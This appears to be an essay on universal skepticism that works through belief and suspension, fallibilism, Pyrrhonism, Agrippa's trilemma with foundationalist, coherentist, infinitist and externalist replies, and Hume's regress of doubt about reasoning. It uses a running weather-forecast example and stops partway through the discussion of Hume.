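# Should one believe nothing? Universal skepticism, the regress of reasons and self-refutation

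## What would it mean to believe nothing?

Universal skepticism is the view that no belief is justified. If it is right, nobody has good enough reason to accept any claim, whether about the weather, simple arithmetic or their own state of mind. The corresponding practice is to suspend judgment on everything. Greek philosophers pursued something like this from roughly the third century BCE to the second century CE, and Descartes and Hume later gave skeptical arguments new forms. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers who write about skepticism today typically treat a skeptical claim as the absurd conclusion of a valid argument whose premises look plausible, and try to find the premise to reject.

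In ordinary speech, a skeptic is often someone who denies what most people accept, for instance that astronauts landed on the moon. That person firmly believes the landing never happened. A universal skeptic would give up both that belief and its opposite. We need a few distinctions to see what would then be left, and we can draw them by asking whether it will rain tomorrow.

### Belief, disbelief and suspension

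Suppose that on Monday evening Ana asks herself whether it will rain on Tuesday. If she takes it to be true that it will rain, she believes it. If she takes it to be false, she disbelieves it, which amounts to believing that Tuesday will be dry. If she looks at a half-clouded sky, cannot tell, and settles on neither answer, she suspends judgment. Suspending judgment, like believing, can be reasonable or unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* entry holds that it is the right response to the question whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, and the wrong response to the question whether Paris is the capital of France. A universal skeptic would suspend judgment on both.

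Suspending judgment about a question differs from never having thought about it. Jane Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, observes that cavemen had no belief about whether a particle collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgment about it, since they could not grasp the question. Much the same is true of questions that a person could grasp but has never considered, such as whether Charles de Gaulle walked along the Seine on 24 July 1967. Starting to think about a question is not enough either. In another of Friedman's cases, a man begins to consider a question, but the plumber arrives and he drops it completely. He has no belief either way, but he has not suspended judgment.

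Friedman concludes that suspension is a distinct attitude, a sort of settled indecision, and that someone can suspend judgment while leaning towards one answer. This attitude might be a belief about oneself, such as Ana's belief that she does not know whether it will rain. That would be awkward for a universal skeptic, because anyone who suspended judgment on everything would then have many beliefs about their own ignorance. Wolfgang Freitag and Alexandra Zinke (2026), in *Suspension and Scepticism*, argue that the skeptical traditions never asked for a special attitude. On their reading, the ancient skeptics and Descartes asked people only to refrain from both belief and disbelief, given suitable cognitive preconditions. If they are right, believing nothing is at least easier to describe, and the preconditions presumably still keep the cavemen from counting as skeptics about the Higgs boson.

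Ana might also put a number on her confidence. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). After hearing a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain, she could reasonably have a credence of 0.7 that it will rain. Whether she then believes that it will rain depends on how credence and belief are related, which philosophers disagree about. Matthew McGrath's *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude?* uses a standard test case, a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner. A ticket holder's credence that her ticket will lose should be 0.9999, but it is still an open question whether she should believe that it will lose or suspend judgment.

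On one extreme view, belief is credence 1, disbelief is credence 0, and suspension is any credence in between. Andrew del Rio (2023) defends this view against an objection of Friedman's in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*. If it were correct, nearly everyone would already be suspending judgment about tomorrow's weather and most other things, so believing nothing would be a much smaller change than it sounds. On the looser, more familiar notion of belief, Ana can believe that it will rain without being certain. Philosophers have not settled whether belief or credence is more fundamental. In a 2020 poll by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, 31 per cent of the 774 respondents chose belief and 31 per cent chose credence, according to its *Survey Results*.

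Replacing belief with credence altogether, as some philosophers would, may not avoid the universal skeptic's challenge. If Ana has no reason to believe anything, it is hard to see what reason she could have for a credence of 0.7 rather than 0.2.

### Knowledge, justification and the chance of error

Now suppose that Ana does believe it will rain on Tuesday, because of a reliable forecast and a falling barometer, but Tuesday turns out dry. She did not know that it would rain, because nobody can know what is false. Her belief was still reasonable. Justification is whatever makes a belief reasonable in this way, so a justified belief can be false. To know something, a person must believe it, the belief must be justified, and it must also be true.

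The claim that nobody knows anything is weaker than the claim that nobody is justified in believing anything. If knowledge requires reasons, then nobody can know anything without them. But as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, a person can lack knowledge for other reasons, such as when their belief is false.

A well-known argument for the weaker claim shows how much belief that claim can allow. Peter Unger's *An Argument for Skepticism* (1974) sets out to prove that "nobody ever knows anything to be so". Its first premise is that if someone knows a thing, it is all right for that person to be absolutely certain of it. Its second is that it is never all right to be absolutely certain of anything. Both premises set aside outside considerations, such as a god who will reward the multitude if one man is certain that tulips are animals. To support the first premise, Unger points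 out that it sounds contradictory to say a man really knew it was raining but was not absolutely certain of it.

One can resist Unger here. He himself describes a man who walks straight to where his cuff links are while doubts go through his mind, and most people would be inclined to say that this man knew where they were. Unger attributes that inclination to loose talk. But suppose he is right and "know" does carry this strict sense. Then Ana does not know that it will rain tomorrow, or even that it is raining now if she is standing in it. It does not follow that she is unreasonable to believe that it is raining, and a skeptic needs a further argument to show that she is.

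The weaker claim may lead to the stronger one. Anyone who accepts a proof that she does not know something seems to have a justified belief that she does not know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as plausible that she is then no longer justified in believing the thing itself. "It will rain, but I don't know that it will" is indeed odd to assert. How well this argument works probably depends on how strict the standard for knowledge is. If knowing requires absolute certainty, then when Ana admits that she does not know, she admits only that she is not absolutely certain, and that looks like a poor reason to stop believing the forecast.

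Fallibilism is the view that no belief ever has conclusive justification, so some possible doubt always remains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* entry distinguishes this view from the claim that all beliefs are false and from any claim about what people feel. Ana may feel no doubt about the rain even though her evidence leaves room for some, or she may fret over a claim that her evidence supports very well.

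Ana could clearly be wrong about the weather. *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* (2025) argues that however strongly experience supports a claim about how things happen to be, the claim might still be false, even if that is extremely unlikely. Deducing the claim from other claims does not remove the possibility of error. "It will rain" follows from "the forecast says rain, and the forecast is correct", but Ana has only inconclusive support for believing that the forecast is correct. Fallibilists extend the point to mathematics. It could not have been false that 2 + 2 = 4, but a person may have learned it from an unreliable teacher, or by a kind of reasoning that sometimes goes wrong.

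Almost all epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justification, call themselves fallibilists, and the great majority are not skeptics. They can be fallibilists without being skeptics because an inconclusive reason may still be a good one. To get from "Ana could be wrong about the rain" to "Ana has no reason to expect rain", a skeptic must add that only conclusive reasons count, or find some other fault in her reasons. The ancient modes of Agrippa are the most famous attempt to find another fault, and they depend on the demand that every reason have a further reason behind it.

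### Doubt about one subject and doubt about everything

Much doubt is harmless. Ana may think forecasts for more than ten days ahead are worthless and still trust tomorrow's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such doubt ordinary skepticism, since it concerns things people readily admit they do not know. Doubt becomes philosophical when it extends to claims hardly anyone would give up, such as that the sun will come out tomorrow.

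Philosophical doubt can still be limited to certain subjects. A moral skeptic thinks that people lack reasons for any belief about right and wrong. An external-world skeptic thinks the same of beliefs about anything outside the mind, and usually argues that all experience could be a dream or could be produced by a computer attached to a brain in a vat. If that argument succeeds, Ana loses her reasons for believing in the clouds but keeps her reasons for believing that she seems to see them. She can also go on believing that the argument is good and that she ought to suspend judgment about the weather. This position is usually called Cartesian skepticism.

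Universal skepticism exempts no belief from doubt. Ana doubts the ten-day forecast because she has compared earlier forecasts with what happened, so she relies on her memory, records and a little arithmetic. A universal skeptic has to doubt these too, along with the advice to suspend judgment. Such a position may be impossible to state without refuting itself. The arguments about dreams and vats are also too weak to establish it, because they leave beliefs about one's own mind alone.

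### Doctrine and practice

The fullest surviving account of ancient skepticism is in *Outlines of Skepticism* (1996 translation) by Sextus Empiricus, who denied that he held skepticism as a doctrine. He probably wrote in the second or third century CE, and his school, the Pyrrhonists, took its name from the earlier philosopher Pyrrho. Sextus begins by saying that people who search for something may find it, conclude that it cannot be found, or go on looking. In philosophy, he says, the Aristotelians, Epicureans and Stoics think they have found the truth, and he calls them dogmatists. Certain members of the Academy, Plato's school, declare that the truth cannot be apprehended, while the skeptics continue to search.

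A man who says that nobody can ever tell whether it will rain is making a sweeping claim, and anyone may ask him how he knows. A woman who has looked into whether it will rain, has not been able to decide, and is still looking makes no claim about what can be known. Sextus is careful to keep to her position. He warns at the start of his book that he does not firmly maintain anything in it and is only reporting, like a chronicler, how things now appear to him. Universal skepticism as a thesis is like the man's position, because saying that no belief is justified is itself a claim about belief.

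Skepticism as a practice has a different structure from skepticism as a thesis. Sextus describes it as a disposition to set things against one another, with a result that comes about in the person without being forced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ancient Skepticism* (2010) distinguishes this from doubt in the later sense. Descartes deliberately tried to doubt what he would ordinarily believe, whereas Sextus's skeptics were troubled by conflicts in how things struck them, tried and failed to settle which side was true, and found that peace of mind followed.

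Interpreters disagree about how much the Pyrrhonist gives up. Sextus grants that honey appears sweet and questions only whether it is sweet. He would allow Ana to say that she feels cold, or that it looks like rain. He refuses to assent to anything "non-evident", meaning the kind of thing the sciences investigate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* entry describes one reading on which the Pyrrhonist lacks only philosophical, scientific and theoretical beliefs, and another on which he has no beliefs at all. Only the second reading describes a practice of believing nothing, and it raises the old question of whether anyone could live that way.

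Conflicting claims lead to suspension of judgment only when neither is more credible than the other, a condition Sextus calls equipollence. One of his examples is a tower that looks round from a distance and square from close up. It cannot be both, and if neither appearance is more credible, the observer can neither affirm nor deny either shape. If someone replies that the closer look is better, a Pyrrhonist will ask what supports that preference, and will then look for something equally persuasive to set against the answer.

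Some of the pairs are much less evenly matched. Sextus opposes the whiteness of snow with an argument from the philosopher Anaxagoras: snow is frozen water, water is dark, therefore snow is dark. Few people will feel drawn to both sides. Sextus's defence is clearest in his explanation of the phrase "I suspend judgment" in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, another translation of the same book. He says only that the two sides appear equal to him at the time, not that they are equal. This may be beyond challenge as a report about Sextus, but it gives a reader who finds the snow plainly white no reason to suspend judgment.

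He also has a reply to arguments that he cannot answer. Before the founder of a school was born, he says, the argument for its system did not yet appear sound, although it really was. In the same way, a sound argument for the opposite side may already exist but not yet have come to light, so one should not yet assent. But the possibility of a future counterargument is only a reason to admit that one may be wrong, which any fallibilist already does. It does not give the opposite side equal weight. If Ana's forecast is 70 per cent, the thought that a better forecast might differ does not bring her to 50 per cent.

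### Who has defended it

Few people have defended universal skepticism outright. Metrodorus of Chios, a student of the Greek atomist Democritus, began a book by declaring that none of us knows anything, not even whether we know or do not know, but this is a claim about knowledge rather than belief. The Pyrrhonists practiced skepticism but, on their own account, held no thesis. The clearest modern defender of the thesis is Unger, who argued in *Ignorance* (1975) that no one can ever have any reason for anything. He concluded that nobody can be happy or sad about anything, or even believe or say that anything is the case.

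Few philosophers share even part of his skepticism. In the latest PhilPapers survey, from 2020, 1,764 respondents answered a question about the external world, and 79.5 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards non-skeptical realism, 6.6 per cent idealism, and 5.4 per cent skepticism. The survey had no question about universal skepticism, but that view includes doubt about the external world and much else, so it presumably has even less support.

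The same philosophers agree far less about what is wrong with the skeptic's argument. PhilPapers asked them for the strongest reply to external-world skepticism, and 22 per cent of the 931 respondents it counted favoured the abductive reply, that a real world explains our experience better than a dream or a deceiver would. Epistemic externalism was favoured by 19 per cent. This is roughly the view that a belief can be justified by facts the believer may be unable to check, such as the reliability of her eyesight.

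## Does every belief need a further reason?

Ana expects rain on Tuesday because the forecast predicts it. Anyone may ask why she trusts the forecast, and then why she trusts whatever she gives as her answer. Ancient skeptics built an argument against all belief from this kind of questioning. Sextus Empiricus credits the argument to "the later Skeptics". The biographer Diogenes Laertius credits it to Agrippa, who probably lived in the first century CE. Historians know almost nothing else about him.

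### Agrippa's five modes

A mode is a standard way of bringing someone to suspend judgment, and Sextus lists five. In the mode of disagreement, the skeptic points to an unsettled dispute about the matter, among ordinary people as well as philosophers. In the mode of regress, he observes that every proof needs a further proof, so the argument has no starting point. In the mode of relativity, he distinguishes how a thing appears to a particular observer in particular circumstances from how it is by nature. He uses the mode of hypothesis against dogmatists who assume something without argument to escape the regress, and the circular mode against a proof that relies on the claim in dispute.

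Sextus then tries to show that no question escapes all five. Suppose people dispute whether honey really is sweet. If nobody can settle the dispute, they should suspend judgment. Someone may think that perception can settle it, but the reliability of perception is also in dispute, so the perception he appeals to needs another to confirm it, and so on. He may appeal to thought instead. But people also dispute the conclusions they reach by thought, and to confirm them he needs either further thoughts, which start a new regress, or perceptions, which make his reasoning circular.

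The dogmatist may then assume something without proof and build on it. Sextus has three answers. First, if assuming a claim makes it credible, someone else can make the opposite claim credible in the same way. Second, if the claim is true, the dogmatist makes it look suspect by assuming it instead of proving it, and if it is false, he is building on a falsehood. Third, if assumptions can settle anything, he might as well assume his conclusion and leave out the argument. The first answer is the strongest, but it works only where nothing else favours either side. A woman who believes she has a headache because she feels one is in a better position than a stranger who assumes she has none.

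Relativity has always looked out of place in this list. It seems only to prompt the demand for a reason, as disagreement does, yet it stands third, among the modes that deal with the answers. Brennan and Lee (2014), in *A Relative Improvement*, try to explain its position by returning to the wording in Diogenes, where the mode states that nothing is grasped by itself but only with something else. They read it as a ban on claims that support themselves. On this reading, the skeptic has a mode for every possible answer. The dogmatist can support his latest reason with a new reason (regress), one he has already used (circularity) or itself (relativity), or he can leave it unsupported (hypothesis).

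The result is neat, but it conflicts with Sextus's own explanation of relativity, so Brennan and Lee have to suppose that he misunderstood the system he was passing on. The argument does not depend on who is right, because a claim that supports itself can count as the smallest possible circular argument.

### The three-way argument

Modern philosophers mostly set disagreement and relativity aside and work with the other three modes, which they call Agrippa's trilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Lammenranta's *Neo-Pyrrhonism* (2017) reconstruct it in nearly the same way. Here, a justified belief is basic if none of its justification comes from other beliefs, and inferred if at least some of it does. The argument runs as follows.

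1. Every justified belief is either basic or inferred.
2. No belief is basic.
3. So every justified belief gets its justification from a chain of other beliefs. (From 1 and 2.)
4. Every such chain goes on for ever, circles back on itself, or stops at an unjustified belief.
5. A chain that goes on for ever does not justify anything.
6. A chain that circles back does not justify anything.
7. A chain that stops at an unjustified belief does not justify anything.
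8. So no belief is justified. (From 3 to 7.)

Ana's belief about Tuesday can run into all three problems. She trusts the forecast because it has been right on most of the days she checked, and she believes that because she remembers checking. If asked why she trusts her memory, she might say that it agrees with her diary, that the diary agrees with her sister's, and so on, with a new reason every time. She could not finish in her lifetime, and every reason she had given would still depend on one she had not yet given. Or she might argue in a circle, saying that she trusts her memory because the diary bears it out, and trusts the diary because she remembers filling it in every evening. Or she might say that she trusts her memory for no reason. The skeptic will then reply that someone else could just as easily trust a memory of the forecasts being wrong.

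Atkinson and Peijnenburg's *Fading Foundations* (2017) describes a man whose phobia makes him believe that there is a poisonous snake under his bed. By coincidence, a snake has escaped from the zoo and is lying there, so his belief is true, but he has no good reason for it. He gains one if a neighbour tells him about the escape, provided that the neighbour's news is not another product of his phobia. To check, he looks at the neighbour's text message from the police, then rings the head of police, then the director of the zoo, who heard about the escape from the curator of the reptile house. The first check is sensible and the last is rather odd, but each answers the same request for a reason, and it is not obvious at what point that request stopped being a good one.

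### Why there are only three options

Premise 4, which lists the three kinds of chain, is a mathematical result. Miao (2023), in *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models*, proves it for any directed graph, meaning any collection of points with arrows between some of them. Here each point is a belief, and an arrow runs from each reason to the belief it supports.

The proof takes only a few lines. Pick any belief and look for an arrow leading into it. If there is one, step back along it to the reason it comes from, and repeat. There are three ways this walk can go. It may reach a belief with no arrow leading into it, which is then a starting point. It may reach a belief it has already passed, and the steps between the two visits form a circle. If neither ever happens, there is always another step to take and it always leads to a new belief, so the walk follows an endless path.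 Every structure of reasons therefore contains a starting point, a circle or an endless path. (Miao's own version begins from the longest path in the graph. An infinite graph may have no longest path even if none of its paths is endless, so it is safer to walk back from a single belief.)

The proof shows that the list of options is complete, but not that anything is wrong with any of them. Miao points out that the proof doesn't depend on the meaning of "justifies", and that the same theorem holds for "causes". It also holds for "is a parent of". A family tree must contain someone without parents, a circle of ancestry or an endless line of ancestors, but nobody concludes from this that people don't exist.

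The graph also leaves out any support that does not come from other beliefs. Miao describes a point with no arrow leading into it as unjustified, but the graph shows only that no other belief supports it. If seeing the rain can justify Ana in believing that it is raining, her belief will still appear as such a point. And anyone with a finite number of beliefs must have these starting points or circles among them, since an endless path without circles needs infinitely many points.

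So the skeptic still has to defend four premises, each of which some philosophers have denied: that no belief is basic, that an endless chain of reasons can't justify a belief, that a circle of reasons can't, and that an unsupported starting point can't.

### Beliefs that rest on experience

Foundationalists deny premise 2 and hold that some beliefs are basic. Aristotle, an early foundationalist, considered the same three options and concluded that proof must begin from things one knows without proof. He argued that nobody can go through infinitely many steps, and that a premise in a circle would have to come both before and after the same conclusion. Peter Klein notes in *Infinitism* that this argument supports only a conditional: if anyone knows something by reasoning, then someone knows something without it. A skeptic can accept the conditional, deny that anyone knows anything without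 reasoning, and conclude that nobody knows anything by reasoning either.

A foundationalist therefore has to explain what justifies a basic belief. For beliefs about the world, the usual answer is experience. A moderate foundationalist holds that when Ana looks at a tomato in good light, her experience justifies her in believing that a tomato is in front of her. A traditional foundationalist holds that it justifies her only in believing that she seems to see one. The traditional view is more cautious, since she could seem to see a tomato when none is there, but it leaves her with a difficult inference from how things seem to how they are.

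Both views face a dilemma that philosophers usually trace to Wilfrid Sellars. Ana's experience either represents the world as being a certain way, for instance as containing something red and round, or it does not. If it does, it can be mistaken, so it seems to need support just as a belief does. If it does not, and is only a raw sensation, it is hard to see how it could give her more reason to believe there is a tomato than a lemon. Donald Davidson held that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief" (quoted by Atkinson and Peijnenburg).

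Foundationalists can accept that experience represents the world without accepting that it therefore needs support. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A person who knows about the illusion still sees the lines as unequal. It is not unreasonable for her to see them that way, though it would be unreasonable for her to believe that they are unequal. How things look to her can be accurate or inaccurate, but it is not the kind of thing for which she needs a reason. If that is right, an experience can stop the regress without needing support itself. Foundationalists must still explain why the way things look should count in favour of believing anything.

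Suppose a foundationalist thinks that a belief is basic if it has some feature, such as coming from clear perception. Klein asks whether that feature makes the belief more likely to be true. He imagines a "Wednesday Foundationalist", who thinks that any belief formed on a Wednesday is basic. Nobody holds this view, because there is no reason to think that beliefs formed on Wednesday are more likely to be true than those formed on Friday. The features foundationalists actually propose sound better only because people think that beliefs with those features are more likely to be true. If the foundationalist agrees, he has given a reason for the basic belief, and the regress continues. If he disagrees or has no idea, he seems to lose his right to hold the belief.

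Lammenranta describes a good reply, in which the foundationalist says that clear perception usually leads to true beliefs, and can even give reasons for saying so, but denies that his perceptual beliefs needed those reasons to be justified. A small child who sees a tomato has never thought about whether eyesight is reliable, but it would be strange to say that she is not justified in thinking the tomato is there. Klein concedes that a claim can be justified for someone even if the further claim "this is justified" is not. He insists only that once somebody has raised the question about reliability, a person who cannot answer it should feel less entitled to the belief. This is plausible where there is some ground for suspicion, such as bad light. But even if Klein is right about adults in discussion, the trilemma needs the stronger claim that the child was never justified at all.

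### Beliefs that support one another

Coherentists deny premise 6, that circles do not justify, though few would defend a circle as small as Ana's diary and her memory. They reject the idea that reasons form a chain. They hold that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, which is better justified the better its parts fit together and explain one another. An individual belief is justified if it belongs to such a system. On this view, Ana's diary, her memory, the barometer and her general knowledge of weather all support one another, so the skeptic has no first link to attack.

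The standard objection is that good novels are coherent too. Atkinson and Peijnenburg recount Bertrand Russell's 1906 example of the respectable Bishop Stubbs, who died in his bed. One can easily build a consistent and detailed story in which he was hanged for murder, and we seem unable to tell that story from the truth by coherence alone. They also cite a 2003 result by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann that a more coherent system need not be more likely to be true than a less coherent one.

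The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related case that is harder to dismiss as mere fiction. One person is reading and another is swimming, and each has a coherent set of beliefs that includes what he is doing. If they swapped all their beliefs, each set would be as coherent as before. But the reader would believe he was swimming even though he saw a page in front of him, and his beliefs would no longer seem justified.

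Coherentists such as Laurence BonJour and Keith Lehrer answer by requiring that an acceptable system include beliefs about the believer's own experiences. This excludes most fiction, because a reader of the Bishop Stubbs story does not regularly have experiences that support it. It is less clear that the requirement deals with the swap. If the reader also has the swimmer's beliefs about his experiences, his system meets the requirement and is still wrong about the page in front of him. If those beliefs must match the experiences he is actually having, then something outside the system of beliefs helps to justify it, and the view is much closer to foundationalism.

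Klein credits Ernest Sosa with observing that this kind of coherentism has the same form as foundationalism, since every belief is justified by one feature, belonging to a coherent set. Klein's question therefore applies here too, and one can ask whether that feature makes a belief likely to be true, just as one can with clear perception. Many epistemologists now combine the two views, so that experience gives a belief some initial support and coherence adds to it. That seems sensible. When Ana's barometer, the forecast and the clouds agree, their agreement is strong evidence of rain only because each is already some evidence of rain on its own.

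### Reasons without end

Infinitists deny premise 5, that endless chains do not justify. The view had hardly any defenders before Klein took it up in the late 1990s. He starts from two constraints that many people would accept. A belief may not appear anywhere in the chain of reasons that supports it, and every reason must have a further reason available, since otherwise the chain would stop at an arbitrary point. Together these constraints imply that the reasons for a justified belief form an endless series that never repeats.

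Many philosophers have rejected the view that reasons go on without end because people have finite minds. In *Human knowledge and the infinite progress of reasoning* (2006), Klein quotes BonJour, who admitted that this argument was hard to make airtight but thought it an adequate reason to reject the view. Klein answers that the reasons must be available to a person, but she has to produce only as many as the situation calls for. A finite mind can have endlessly many beliefs available if it knows a rule that yields them. Someone who has never thought about the number 5,318,009 can say at once that it is larger than 5,318,008, because she knows a rule that works for every number. But nobody has described a rule that yields endless new reasons for expecting rain, each supporting the one before, and most people run out of things to say soon after they mention their memory and their senses.

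A second difficulty is explaining where the justification comes from. If each belief in the series is justified only on condition that the next one is, an endless series seems to contain only conditions. It is like a queue with Ana at the front, in which each person will pay the one ahead once the person behind has paid him. Making the queue endless does not put any money into it. Klein traces the objection to a principle that foundationalists and skeptics share, that reasoning can pass justification along but cannot create it, and he rejects that principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* explains his view that giving a good reason for a belief improves its standing, even if the believer has not yet given a reason for that reason. Ana is in a better position once she has mentioned the forecast, and in a better one still once she has mentioned its record.

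That description of ordinary reasoning is convincing, but it does not favour infinitism in particular, because a foundationalist can also agree that each further reason improves a belief. The fact that more reasons are better also does not show that a belief without them is worthless. And it is doubtful that a wholly unjustified reason improves a belief at all, as when the man with the phobia cites a neighbour he has imagined. Fumerton, in *Infinitism*, suggests that Klein may have described what makes a belief defensible rather than what makes it justified, and this suggestion fits the examples well.

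Infinitists need to distinguish a belief that is actually justified from one for which a justification is merely available. Zhao (2021), in *Can Infinitists Handle the Finite Mind Objection and the Distinction Objection?*, argues that the best way to draw this distinction is incompatible with Klein's reply about finite minds. Wright (2013) argues that infinitists cannot answer the skeptic, because they would have to show that some belief has an infinite series of reasons behind it. This demand may be too strong, since one can find fault with a skeptic's premise without proving that its opposite holds in some particular case. Still, infinitism looks like the least promising of the three replies for beliefs such as Ana's. It may do better when reasons only make a claim probable, because the influence of the starting point then usually fades as the chain gets longer, as Atkinson and Peijnenburg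 show.

Premise 7, that a chain ending in an unjustified belief justifies nothing, also has opponents. Some philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein think every chain ends in things people take for granted, which are neither justified nor unjustified.

### Reliable belief without a stated reason

In all these replies, Ana has something she could mention if asked, even if it is only how things look to her. Externalists do not require this. According to reliabilism, the best-known version of externalism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. If Ana's eyesight is in fact reliable, she is justified in believing that it is raining when she sees rain, and premise 2 is false.

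Klein finds an early form of the idea in Aristotle, who traced the starting points of knowledge to perception, then memory, then experience. It accounts well for children and animals, which know a good deal without defending any of it. But it seems to make justification rather easy to get. Klein quotes Sosa's remark that there is a sense in which even a supermarket door "knows" when someone approaches. Sosa thought human knowledge involves more, including some ability to reflect on one's beliefs and see how they fit together.

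The usual complaint is that externalists change the question. According to Lammenranta, the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that a person looking for good reasons to believe that she is not a brain in a vat gets no help from hearing that she may know it anyway if her beliefs are reliably connected to the world. She wanted to know whether they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar complaint from philosophers who think the task is to work out from the inside whether one's beliefs are justified.

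The complaint is fair if the question is whether Ana can satisfy herself, from a neutral starting point, that her beliefs are justified. Nobody can do that for all of their beliefs together. Sosa argued that any complete account of why one's beliefs are justified must be circular, endless or dependent on something it takes for granted, and the graph theorem suggests why. But the trilemma's conclusion is that no belief is justified, which is different from saying that nobody can prove to a doubter that some belief is. If reliability is enough for justification, that conclusion is false as long as somebody's eyesight is reliable. The skeptic would have to show that it is not, or that reliability is not enough, and pointing out that Ana cannot prove her eyesight reliable does neither. Externalists have shown only that she is justified if her eyesight is reliable, which may not comfort her but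 is enough to block the argument.

### Does the demand for reasons have a reason?

The argument depends on the principle that a belief is justified only if a further justified belief supports it. If nothing supports this principle, then by its own standard nobody is justified in accepting it. If another belief supports it, that belief needs support too, and the principle faces the same trilemma as every other belief. Exempting the principle would concede that at least one claim needs no further reason, and a foundationalist will then ask why other claims can't be exempt too.

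In a passage of Diogenes Laertius that Brennan and Lee translate, the ancient skeptics reply to people who hold that some things need no proof by saying that this claim too needs proof. Aristotle had complained about such demands long before, saying that the people who make them "seek a reason for things for which no reason can be given". Each side can ask the other to prove its principle, and neither can do so without relying on something the other rejects. A Pyrrhonist would be satisfied with this stalemate, because he need not believe that everything needs proof if he can get his opponents to admit that they believe it.

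Lammenranta thinks that ordinary practice gives some support to the view that a person is justified in a belief only if she can defend it against appropriate challenges. People talk about who knows what largely to pick out good informants. If Ana tells her neighbour that it will rain and he is not convinced, he asks how she knows, and if she has no answer he will not rely on her. If that view is right, disagreement, which modern versions of the trilemma leave out, matters to whether Ana is justified, because there is always somebody she cannot convince.

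But the neighbour asks because he doubts her, and he stops when she says something he accepts. His practice supports the principle that a belief needs a reason once somebody has properly challenged it. It does not show that every belief needs a reason, or that every possible doubter's challenge is proper. Some philosophers also think that people must be able to answer challenges in order to assert something to others, but not in order to be justified in believing it. Ana may be justified in feeling quite sure where she left her keys, yet have nothing to tell a stranger who disputes it.

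Michael Williams, whom Lammenranta cites, concludes that the trilemma shows only that the demand for reasons is too strong. A skeptic can object that this assumes some beliefs are justified, which is the point in dispute. But anyone who weighs the skeptic's argument has to compare the plausibility of its premises with the plausibility of denying its conclusion. The premise here, the demand for reasons, is a general principle that draws its appeal from cases like the snake, where there was a particular ground for suspicion. Ana's belief that she has a headache gives no such ground, and nobody disputes it. Sextus did not challenge reports of that kind, but a universal skeptic has to, and Agrippa's modes do not clearly supply the argument needed. A foundationalist who wins this point has defended only Ana's belief about her headache, and still has to explain how beliefs like that could justify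 one about Tuesday's rain.

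## Does doubt about one's own reasoning reduce every probability to nothing?

Even if Ana cannot go on giving reasons for ever, she may think that the reasons she has make rain probable. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argues that she should lower her confidence because people make mistakes when they reason. He adds that her estimate of how often she makes mistakes may also be wrong, so she should lower her confidence again, and so on until she believes nothing.

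Hume's regress depends on higher-order doubt, meaning doubt about the reliability of one's own reasoning, and everyone has grounds for some doubt of this kind. Unlike Agrippa's regress, it does not assume that every reason needs a further reason. Hume also lets inconclusive reasons count, so pointing out that a fallible belief can still be reasonable does not answer him. But his argument applies only to beliefs that come from reasoning, and Ana's belief that she has a headache probably does not.

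### From certainty to probability to nothing

Hume starts by saying that the rules of arithmetic are certain but people sometimes misapply them. He concludes that we should treat reason as a cause that usually produces truth but sometimes fails, and consider how often it has failed. Mathematicians grow more confident in a proof each time they check it, and even more when their friends approve. Merchants lay out their accounts so that errors will show, rather than relying on the accountant's skill alone.

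*The worst ever conceived by a man of genius* (Peijnenburg and Atkinson, 2020) takes its title from the philosopher David Stove's verdict on Hume's argument. It uses the sum of the first thousand whole numbers as an example. Suppose a mathematician called Maurice adds them by hand, in 999 additions, and correctly gets 500,500. If he gets each addition right 99.99 per cent of the time, and one slip does not make another more likely, the chance that he made no slips is only about 90 per cent, so he should not be certain of his answer.

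Hume thinks the same holds for the simplest sums. He argues that if we shorten a long sum number by number, we never find the point at which probability turns into certainty. He also argues that if any single addition were certain, every addition would be, and so would the total. This second argument is weak, because someone can be certain that 1 and 2 make 3 without being certain what 997 and 496,506 make. Some truths about numbers may be so obvious that nobody has to calculate them. But Hume needs only the claim that most reasoning can go wrong, which few people would dispute.

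Hume's next step, the original one, is to doubt Maurice's judgment that his arithmetic is fairly reliable. Because this judgment could also be wrong, Hume says Maurice is rationally obliged to add a new doubt about it, then a doubt about his handling of that doubt, and so on without end. Each doubt slightly weakens his confidence in the sum, even when he decides in his own favour, because that decision is also only probable. Hume holds that nothing finite can survive endless reductions, so the result must be "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

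### The possibility that the usual reconstruction leaves out

To test this, let A be the claim that the sum is 500,500. Let B be the judgment that A has a probability of at least three quarters. Let C be the judgment that B has a probability of at least three quarters, and so on. P(A) is Maurice's credence in A, and P(A|B) is the credence he should have in A if B is true.

According to Peijnenburg and Atkinson, philosophers who put Hume's argument into symbols, among them Charles Peirce, W. V. Quine and Richard Popkin, have assumed that he multiplies:

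P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B)

P(B) is then P(B|C) × P(C), and so on, which makes P(A) a product of infinitely many numbers below 1. If each is 0.9, Maurice's credence in A falls to 0.81 after two steps, 0.35 after ten and less than 0.0001 after a hundred.

Some critics have replied that such a product need not reach zero. If one multiplies 3/4 by 8/9, then by 15/16, 24/25 and so on, the result keeps falling but never drops below a half. So Hume is wrong that endless reductions always leave nothing. His Scottish contemporary Thomas Reid made a similar point about endless series. But this example works only because the factors get ever closer to 1. Robert Fogelin has answered on Hume's behalf that the product does go to zero if every doubt removes at least some fixed fraction, however small. It would be odd if Maurice's judgments about his own judgments became ever closer to perfect the further he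 went, so Hume's argument can survive this objection.

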